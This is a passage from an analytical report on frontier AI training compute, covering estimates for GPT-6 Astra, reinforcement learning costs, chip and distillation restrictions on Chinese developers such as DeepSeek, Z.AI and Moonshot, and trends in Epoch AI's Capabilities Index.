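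Epoch AI cautions that the tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies by benchmark. It presumably doesn't extend to knowledge of facts, where GPT-4.5 was far ahead of the reasoning model o3-mini. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. It is unclear whether the total should include the training of a large model that writes training text for a smaller one.

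Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would use much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute had been growing by as much as tenfold every four months. At that rate it would match pretraining compute within a year, after which OpenAI could no longer increase it cheaply. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of good text or of reinforcement learning tasks might prove the forecast wrong.

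### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was the company's first run on that many GPUs.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips in "NVLink72" racks. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) concludes that he almost certainly meant 100,000 GPUs, in about 1,400 racks. One sentence in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) instead gives the number as 100,000 server racks, which would be 7.2 million GPUs at 72 per rack. Sales figures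 support the smaller number, since Nvidia had sold only about 48,000 such racks to all its customers by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

OpenAI has not said how long the run took or how many operations it used, but the number of GPUs allows a rough calculation. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a Blackwell GPU's speed as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, then

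C ≈ 100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 37 times the estimate for GPT-4. The duration and utilisation are guesses. Sixty days at 30% would give 4 × 10²⁶, and 180 days at 50% would give 2 × 10²⁷. *GPT 6*, an outsider's timeline, places pretraining between about January and July 2026, which suggests the upper half of the range. OpenAI could also have used lower-precision arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on the same chips. It also has not said how it divided the run between pretraining and reinforcement learning, though its *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets" on both.

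Epoch AI's forecast was right if OpenAI meant "largest" in compute as well as in number of GPUs. But Astra was a much smaller step than its name suggests. Under the old naming convention, GPT-6 would have had 10,000 times GPT-4's compute.

The run also appears to fall below the trend of fivefold annual growth. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 would have produced a run of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, and starting from Grok 3 gives nearly the same number. The 90-day estimate for Astra is a seventh of that, and even 180 days at 50% utilisation would reach only about a third. Unless another developer trained a larger model, growth in the largest runs had slowed by 2026.

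### Experiments and reinforcement learning

OpenAI was not short of chips overall. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

By these totals, OpenAI would have had around 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, when it was training GPT-4.5, so a run on 40,000 to 100,000 of them used between a fifth and a half of its capacity. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, only a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI could have made that run several times larger if it had been willing to give up other uses of its GPUs or to link distant sites.

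Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said in remarks quoted by Transformer that a developer wants to be sure of its methods before it commits to a long, expensive run. Gaining that certainty can take a lot of compute. Microsoft's two test runs, which contradicted each other, together used nearly as much as its main run.

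Reinforcement learning also takes far more compute than it did in 2023. Much of the work is generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is the same computation as serving the model to users. Hardware that serves a large model badly is therefore also bad for training it with reinforcement learning.

### Serving, and the price of GPT-4.5

OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. In April 2025, less than two months after releasing the model, OpenAI said it would remove it from its developer service in July, though paying subscribers could use it for longer. Astra, which probably took more compute to train, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI.

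Changes in hardware may explain part of the difference. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. In Epoch AI's example, the open model Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes when compressed. Reading them once serves every user in a batch, so each user's share of the reading falls as the batch grows. But the chips must also keep a record of each user's text in memory, which takes about 0.28 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens and 16 times as much for 128,000.

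An older server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. Loading the model leaves 140 gigabytes, enough to hold the records of about 30 users with long texts. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs has 13,400 gigabytes and could hold the records of nearly 2,900 such users, about ten times as many per GPU.

The gap widens for larger models. A model with 8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit in a single Blackwell rack. Its parameters alone would need 13 H100 servers, and data moves much more slowly between servers than inside one. According to this argument, serving hardware limited the size of practical models until developers had enough Blackwell racks, which for OpenAI was in 2026. Nvidia had barely begun delivering the racks when GPT-4.5 came out.

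The argument is plausible but hard to confirm, because OpenAI has published neither model's size. It would explain why GPT-4.5 was so expensive and why OpenAI didn't build a reasoning model on it. But Astra could be the smaller of the two, and prices also reflect competition. Epoch AI doubts that serving costs were decisive for GPT-5, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller, cheaper one.

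### The shortage of spring 2026

Competition for chips continued after new hardware arrived. By the spring of 2026, customers were using AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and process far more tokens than a chat. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, traffic through OpenAI's developer service rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March. The hourly price of renting a Blackwell GPU rose 48% in two months, to $4.08.

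Anthropic's service for developers was down for nearly 23 hours in the 90 days to 8 April, an availability of 98.95%. Established cloud companies usually achieve 99.99%, equivalent to 13 minutes of outages over the same period. OpenAI announced that it would close its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for products built on its next model, Spud. Sora had once competed with Orion for chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she spent much of her time looking for capacity.

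In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's Blackwell GPUs could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 if requests were short, but only 500 million if each request had 128,000 tokens of input. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so there was plenty of capacity for chat but possibly too little for agents. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. The demand estimates are weak because nobody knows how many of those tokens come from small, cheap models.

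OpenAI trained Astra during or soon after this shortage. It closed a product and rationed others but went ahead with its largest training run. The shortage therefore did not stop large-scale training, though it may have limited the share of chips OpenAI was willing to use for it.

### Is reinforcement learning a temporary bargain?

Reinforcement learning was a cheap alternative to larger pretraining runs partly because developers had been spending so little on it. The table extends Epoch AI's illustration by increasing post-training spending tenfold at each step while pretraining spending stays at $200 million.

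| Post-training | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $202 million | |
| $20 million | $220 million | 9% |
| $200 million | $400 million | 82% |
| $2 billion | $2.2 billion | 5.5 times |
| $20 billion | $20.2 billion | 9.2 times |

The first two steps together only double total training compute. The next step multiplies it by 5.5 and the one after by 9.2, close to the tenfold increase that such a step requires in pretraining. The researcher Toby Ord is among those who expect progress to slow for this reason. He adds that reinforcement learning yields little information per unit of compute. A model may generate thousands of tokens and be trained only on whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining every token provides a correction.

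*Slowdown After 2028* raises a different doubt, that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. It cites an experiment that gave models several attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the original base models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. The training apparently made the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve, but left them unable to solve some others that the base models could. In another experiment, a thousand worked examples were enough to bring a model close to the level reached with reinforcement learning.

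Those experiments used short training runs of 150 to 450 steps. The article acknowledges that much more compute might create new abilities, as it did for the game-playing program AlphaZero. It also said in 2025 that nobody had publicly shown the method generalising far beyond competition mathematics and coding. Astra's results in operating ordinary software make that claim harder to defend, although OpenAI had also improved its pretraining by then.

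The period before 2026 is easier to interpret because, on Zvi's reading, the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. So for more than a year, post-training accounted for most of OpenAI's progress, with no obvious slowdown.

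A steady rise is still compatible with Ord's argument. If developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, they were using exponentially more compute for each additional 14 points, and the gains would shrink as soon as compute stopped growing at that pace. OpenAI's return to a very large training run in 2026 would make sense if the reinforcement learning gains that took little compute were running out, but the Texas site being ready could also explain it.

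### The 2024 study of limits to 2030

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined four constraints on the largest training runs: electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency. Latency, the time signals need to pass through the model's layers and between chips, sets a minimum length for every training step, however many chips a developer adds. In the study, published three months before the reports about Orion, they concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. Starting from the 90-day estimate for Astra, a developer would need to increase training compute about 3.6-fold a year to reach that level by the end of 2030.

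Power supply has so far grown roughly as expected. Epoch AI's study projected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. By late 2026 the largest data centres were approaching a gigawatt, and Epoch AI estimates that developers can build one that size in about two years. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, six times the estimate for Astra. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that 10 gigawatts spread over many sites could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

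Chip supply looks like a tighter limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could grow faster than chip sales because together they used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But if their compute grew fivefold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double annually and reach 100% in about two years. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend on total chip production after that. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI warns that this contribution could end after 2027.

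Data may limit training sooner than the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies. *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements showing that mixture-of-experts models need several times as many tokens per active parameter to make the best use of their compute. It suggests 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses one thirty-second of its parameters at a time. At that ratio, a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 180 trillion tokens instead of 52 trillion. The larger figure exceeds the estimated stock of good web text. A developer could repeat text or use a less sparse model, but either would lose some efficiency.

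Sevilla and colleagues examined what would be technically possible without fully analysing whether anyone would pay for it. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that money will run out first. It estimates that a leading training system will cost about $140 billion in 2028 and, at the same rate of growth, $770 billion in 2030. It considers the 2030 figure unaffordable unless AI earns far more by then. Growth is already slightly behind the paper's forecast, which expected 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's Texas site in 2026. OpenAI trained Astra on just over 100,000, and Huang described another 400,000 as still to come.

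But spending was still rising fast in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, so for now this is enough to keep compute growing at roughly its old rate. Spending can't grow this fast for long. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and tripling that every year would bring it to $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than the whole industry's present capital spending on AI.

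## Chinese developers under chip and distillation restrictions

Chinese developers have less choice than OpenAI did about how many chips to give to a large training run. The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were also trying to stop Chinese companies from training models on their models' outputs. Because these restrictions come from outside the companies, their effect on each company's next model is a rough natural experiment on how much chips and data matter.

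### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and outsiders expected a successor called R2. That August, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, another Chinese company. Government officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips.

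The list of releases published by DeepSeek (2026) does not include R2. A week after Semafor's report, the company released V3.1, an update of V3, the general model on which it had built R1. V3.2 followed in December 2025 and a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, 16 months after V3. V4 can answer directly or reason first, so by then DeepSeek had little need for a separate reasoning series. The absence of R2 is therefore partly a matter of naming, and the long wait for V4 is better evidence of a delay.

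Press accounts give two explanations for that wait. Summarising a Wall Street Journal report, The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* says that DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers in 2025 but found the results inadequate. It says the company then switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training, and the project began to progress. According to The Standard's *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026), Nvidia had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called it "farfetched". Bloomberg instead reported that DeepSeek had spent months rewriting its software to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026).

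DeepSeek may have done both. If the Journal's account is right, DeepSeek's experience is the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, because the same team made little progress on one kind of chip and then advanced on another. But by then the team had also spent more time solving its other problems.

Beijing contributed to the shortage. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with US rules, but in August 2025 the Chinese government warned companies not to buy it. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of the more powerful H200. Disagreements in both countries then held up shipments, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*.

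DeepSeek has not disclosed which processors trained V4, according to The Standard's *China's AI darling DeepSeek previews new model adapted for Huawei chip technology* (2026). The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes a technique for speeding up communication between chips, which it tested on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The model ran at least 1.5 times faster with the technique, which is evidence that V4 works on Huawei chips but not that it was trained on them. Huawei claims that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, all of Flash's pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only a fifth of the total for the two models.

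V4 also had training problems that DeepSeek does not attribute to its chips. Its loss repeatedly jumped, and returning to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent further jumps. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. They stopped this feedback by choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters while the rest of the model used the current ones. Training ran about 20% slower with this fix on, so the software switched it on only after a jump. DeepSeek doesn't report how much time it lost to the problem.

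Chinese developers have since used domestic chips for more of the work. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips had been used to post-train DeepSeek's full 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. But Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training, though they have done well at running models, as Feng (2026) notes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip for V5 in 2027, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets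 Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

On 26 November 2026, Reuters cited unnamed sources as saying that two more Chinese developers faced delays. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. One source said the model, designed with about 3 trillion parameters, was late partly because US companies had become better at blocking distillation. A new US rule on rented computing power could postpone the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

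Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents the computers it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations said that the usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot lost all overseas access, because providers in China could not replace the lost capacity. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 could be delayed until around the middle of 2027.

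| Model | Reported delay | Already happened or forecast? | Cause that sources gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's successor to R1 | Postponed by August 2025 | Happened | Failed training on Huawei chips |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Preview only in April 2026 | Happened | Poor results on Chinese chips; rewriting software for them |
| GLM-5.5 | Not out by 26 November 2026 | Happened, by days or weeks | Partly blocked distillation |
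| GLM-5.5 | First quarter of 2027 or later | Forecast | US rule on rented computing power |
| Kimi K4 | Around mid-2027 | Forecast | Loss of overseas computing power |

Reuters published its report before November was over, so the delay to GLM-5.5 had barely begun. One source also said that Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, which would make November an ambitious date.

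The forecast for Kimi K4 depends on what counts as a major release. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On a six-month schedule, K4 would be due in January 2027. But Moonshot built K2.5 by training K2's base model further. If only whole-number releases count, K3 came a year after K2, and K4 would keep that pace if it arrived in mid-2027, though Moonshot might not release an intermediate model before then.

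### The rule on rented computing power

Older US rules mainly controlled where chips could be shipped, so Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that supplying chips for training Chinese companies' models was a "red flag" for possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. It also covers chips already installed if the data centre's use of them changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule still applies if the company hires another company to train the model, according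 to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, or about 16,000 units, so the threshold is around 750 H100s.

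At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about three months to match the computation used to pretrain V4-Flash, just over a year for V4-Pro, and more than two years for the estimated computation behind GPT-4. A developer below the threshold can therefore run experiments and train small models, but a new flagship would take too long. Combining several sites doesn't help, because the limit applies to the total across linked data centres, including sites that share workloads, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Moving to Europe, where Reuters reports that Moonshot has been looking for capacity, wouldn't help either, because the rule is worldwide.

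Companies that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and the government will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). So the rule is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 missed November, though it may have affected new contracts sooner. Reuters cites reports that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

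### Blocked distillation as a shortage of data

A strong model's worked answers to hard questions resemble the material that OpenAI paid experts to write for Orion, but cost a competitor much less to collect. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, they would total about 400 billion tokens, just over 1% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining data. Blocking such exchanges therefore removes a small amount of text that is expensive to replace.

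Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, told VOA that blocked distillation would hurt sooner because it affects the post-training of intermediate releases. He said limits on rented computing power would have a major effect on the pretraining of flagships. Although GLM-5.5 is a flagship, Reuters' source blamed blocked distillation for part of its delay.

Developers can make their own teachers instead. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into one model. That model, the student, writes an answer, and training reduces a measure of how far it differs from the specialist at each token:

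Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x))

Here q(x) is the probability the student gives to a possible next token x, p(x) is the specialist's probability for it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The sum is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and grows when the student gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under the specialist. DeepSeek can read these probabilities from its own specialists, whereas a company that copies Claude's answers gets only the text. But training the specialists takes compute, so a developer that loses access to other companies' answers needs more of it, and the new rule makes compute harder to rent.

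Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, and told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. But Reuters' source said that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. The architecture could account for most of K3's gains even if the model also learned from competitors' answers. To find out whether it does, Moonshot would have to train K3 again without those answers.

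Other evidence also suggests that the practice is common. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train on answers from ChatGPT and other US models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally use text generated by OpenAI's models for V3, but its web crawl may have picked some up.

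### Doing more with less

Three days before Reuters' report, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Reuters cites no independent test of this, and Z.AI has an interest in making the claim because its own 3-trillion-parameter model is late. Like DeepSeek in 2025, Z.AI responded by improving a model it already had.

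DeepSeek has published more evidence of such savings. With an input of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2. Its engineers also arranged the work so that chips receive the tokens for the next group of experts while computing with the current one. By their calculation, a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second then needs a connection of only about 160 gigabytes a second. A faster connection adds little, so chips with slower connections become more useful.

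DeepSeek's comparison of its base models also shows what efficiency does not replace.

| Base model | Parameters used per token | SimpleQA Verified (facts) | FACTS Parametric (facts) | MATH (mathematics) | BigCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 37 billion | 28.3% | 27.1% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 30.1% | 33.9% | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 55.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 59.2% |

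Flash uses about a third as many parameters per token as V3.2 and scores slightly higher on factual knowledge, though it is weaker at mathematics and code. Pro, which used nearly four times Flash's pretraining compute on almost the same amount of text, scores almost twice as high as Flash on factual knowledge. After post-training, Flash reaches similar results to Pro on reasoning tests when it generates more text before answering. A developer with too little compute to train a model like Pro would therefore get a model that falls short mainly in factual knowledge, and could recover much of the reasoning performance by using more compute for each answer.

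Limited compute also constrains serving. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", Baptista reported for Reuters. The company expected Pro's price to fall once Huawei shipped enough Ascend 950 systems.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI publish open models, whose parameters anyone can download, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning. In its highest-effort mode, V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek was judging its own model, and the gap in factual knowledge may be wider. The estimate also predates GPT-6 Astra, which may have taken around 80 times as much compute to train as V4-Pro took to pretrain.

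A gap of a few months doesn't prove that the restrictions failed, either. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion article from August 2025, argued that they had, because Z.AI released the strong GLM-4.5 about six months after Washington sanctioned it. The article also argued from the model's ability to run on only eight H20 chips, but training a model takes far more hardware than serving it. A developer that trains on answers from its competitors' models can also stay close behind them with much less compute, until they find a way to stop it. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term. Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team gave Chinese companies at best a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

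### Separating the causes

GLM-5.5 would have four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4's underlying model, so it might have been late even with unlimited chips and data. DeepSeek changed V4's chips, size, attention design and training algorithm all at once, which may also have contributed to its delay. The people describing these delays have interests that could affect their accounts. Employees of a late project may prefer to blame the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of copying, and Huawei wants to sell chips.

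A better test of the rule may come in 2027. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, whereas other Chinese developers combine Nvidia and domestic chips. If the government refuses licences and the next models from Moonshot and Alibaba are late while other developers' models arrive on time, the rule will be the most likely cause of the delay. DeepSeek will be a poor comparison because it plans to change its training chips that year.

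## Release dates, capability trends and delays made for safety

US restrictions may explain delays to Chinese models, but not to American ones. If a shortage of text, training problems or a lack of compute had slowed the whole field after GPT-4, the best available models should have improved more slowly, whichever company made them. Release dates are a poor measure of improvement, although they are easy to check.

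### OpenAI's release dates

OpenAI has the best-known series of numbered frontier models. The table counts the months between public releases.

| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | June 2020 to March 2023 | 33 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | March 2023 to February 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | August 2025 to September 2026 | 13 |

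GPT-5 came later than many outsiders had expected, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was four months shorter than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 was less than half as long. Taken at face value, the dates in the table show that OpenAI was releasing new generations faster.

The length of the wait for GPT-5 depends on which model OpenAI chose to give that name. Its executives had no set criteria for GPT-5, and they gave the name to a later project when Orion disappointed them. If they had called Orion GPT-5, the wait would have been 23 months, even with the same models released on the same dates.

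OpenAI also released important models outside the GPT series. One was o3, which the table omits because it has no GPT number. When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it described it as its most powerful reasoning model and claimed new records for it, including in coding. Less than four months later, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the new model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", which included o3.

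GPT version numbers no longer represent a fixed increase in scale. Under OpenAI's old convention, Astra's estimated raw compute would make it about GPT-4.8.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

In November 2024, The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* took the reports about Orion as a sign that progress was flattening out. Part of its evidence was that no model had improved significantly since early 2023 on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions. But GPT-4 had already answered about 86% of them correctly, so even a much better model could gain only a few points.

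Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids relying on a single test. Epoch AI launched it with nearly 40 benchmarks. Different models have taken different tests, so a simple average would favour models that happened to take the easy ones. In its basic form, the method instead assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A fitting procedure finds the values that best match all the known scores at once. A new, harder test can join the scale once some models have taken both it and older tests. For illustration, if ten index points raise a model's score on some test from 50% to 73%, the next ten raise it to 88% and the ten after that to 95%.

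The table gives rounded scores for some of the models that led the index when they came out. The GPT-4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scores come from Epoch AI's analysis of the acceleration, and the Astra score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The other scores come from Epoch AI's page on the trend since 2024.

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
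| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 145 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

From GPT-4 to o1-mini, the best score rose by about 7 points a year, and from o1-mini to Astra by nearly 15. Epoch AI finds almost the same change, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. OpenAI began its main Orion run in May 2024, so the reported delays fall within the period of faster growth. OpenAI, the company with the best-documented training trouble, made six of the eight record-setting models in the table.

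The gain on the index also varies from one version number to the next. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 but only 3 higher than o3, and Astra scored 16 higher than GPT-5.

Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the measures gave strong evidence of an acceleration. The estimated date, April 2024, is less certain. It is five months before the first reasoning models, to which Epoch AI attributes the change, and Epoch AI concedes that looking for a single turning point may be too simple if the acceleration was gradual.

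Scores also differ between editions of the index. Lee gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Seven weeks after Astra's release, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better. A lead of one or two points therefore means little, but the rise of 40 points since GPT-4 is far too large to be explained by such revisions.

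### Could a rising index hide a pretraining slowdown?

The index measures finished products, so it can rise through post-training even when pretraining brings no improvement. This apparently happened at OpenAI, whose best score rose by 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, during a long period when, according to Zvi, the loss of its base models stayed flat.

The choice of tests also affects how fast an index rises. Reasoning models are especially good at mathematics and coding, so an index with many such tests will rise quickly when reasoning improves. Lee calculated separate indices for the two subjects. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. At 14 points a year, the gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress.

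*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that the size of an index point depends on the assumptions of the model behind the index, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. It adds that what AI models can do partly determines which benchmarks exist. If researchers wrote more tests of long mathematical reasoning because models had begun to do well at it, some of the measured acceleration would reflect that choice. The finding that progress became twice as fast therefore holds on Epoch AI's scale but might not hold on another.

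Models without reasoning are a better measure of progress in pretraining. They have gained about 6 points a year since September 2024, compared with roughly 8 points a year for all frontier models before April 2024. This suggests a mild slowdown, though the real one may be smaller, because in the later period developers were turning their best base models into reasoning models, which removed them from the comparison.

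According to the index, the trouble with larger models in 2024 did not slow the best available products below their earlier pace. Progress might still have been faster than 15 points a year with both good reasoning methods and a steady supply of better base models.

Time horizons give a rough second check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, measured by the time a person needs for it, that a model can complete half the time. Globaia traces the figure from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, and Epoch AI found that its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, so the method is of little use for the newest models. Naam also argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks are too tidy, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter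 tasks in real work. If he is right, the horizons overstate what models can do, but they still show no sign of a slowdown in 2024.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2024, the absence of an expected model usually suggested weak results or an unfinished training run. By 2026, developers were also stopping work they could have continued.

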